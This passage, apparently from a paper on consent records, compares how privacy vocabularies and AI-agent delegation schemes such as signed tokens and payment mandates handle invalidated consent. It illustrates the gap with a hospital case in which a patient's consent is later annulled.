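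GConsent is an ontology, a structured set of terms, for recording consent under the GDPR. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a World Wide Web Consortium community group maintains, covers privacy more broadly. Both have a status for invalidated consent, separate from those for withdrawn, refused and expired consent. The seven states of Apeiron and colleagues leave out this distinction. The Data Privacy Vocabulary gives the example of an authority or court finding that consent did not meet the requirements. Such a finding, which is annulment in the terms above, invalidates both earlier and later uses of the consent.

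The consequences of invalidation are described only in the explanatory note. Setting Vera's consent to "invalidated" on 30 June does not, by itself, mark the reading of 10 March as a breach or require Ruben to delete his copy. Other software has to contain those rules. A single status also can't show whether her consent was void from the start or valid until the ruling. Neither list has an entry for consent that is under challenge, so between 9 and 30 June the hospital would have to leave her consent as "given" or call it "unknown".

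### Delegation to AI agents

Recent schemes for AI agents focus on proving that a person authorised an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending websites' existing login and permission protocols. The user issues a delegation token, a signed credential that identifies the user and the agent and limits what the agent may do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) uses signed "mandates" to show what a shopper told an agent to buy. *Anumati*, the 2026 preprint on consent between agents, adds evidence of what the agent did afterwards.

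The hospital could use these records to check that Vera's key signed the instruction, that the instruction covered sleep studies, and that it had not expired or been revoked. But the signature would be the same even if she had been sedated or Ruben had lied to her. None of the schemes has a standard field for a finding that the person's agreement was defective, or a rule for what follows from such a finding.

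Revocation is the nearest substitute. On 30 June the hospital can revoke the agent's token, and any later request will fail. The log will still correctly show that the token was valid on 10 March. To record that the reading was still a breach, the hospital needs a separate entry that names the affected consent, the date from which it was invalid and who made the finding. The hospital must also tell everyone who acted on the token. If Vera's agent had passed her consent to three other services, each would keep treating its copy of her data as lawfully obtained until someone told it about the ruling.
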